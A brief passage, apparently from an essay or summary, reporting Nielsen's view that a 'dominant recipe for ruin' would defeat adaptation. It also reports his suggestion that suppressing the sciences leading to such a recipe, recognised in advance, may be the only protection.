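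Adaptation would probably fail against what Nielsen calls a dominant recipe for ruin, which is extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have built. He thinks the only protection may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. To do so, people would have to recognise those branches before anyone found the recipe.
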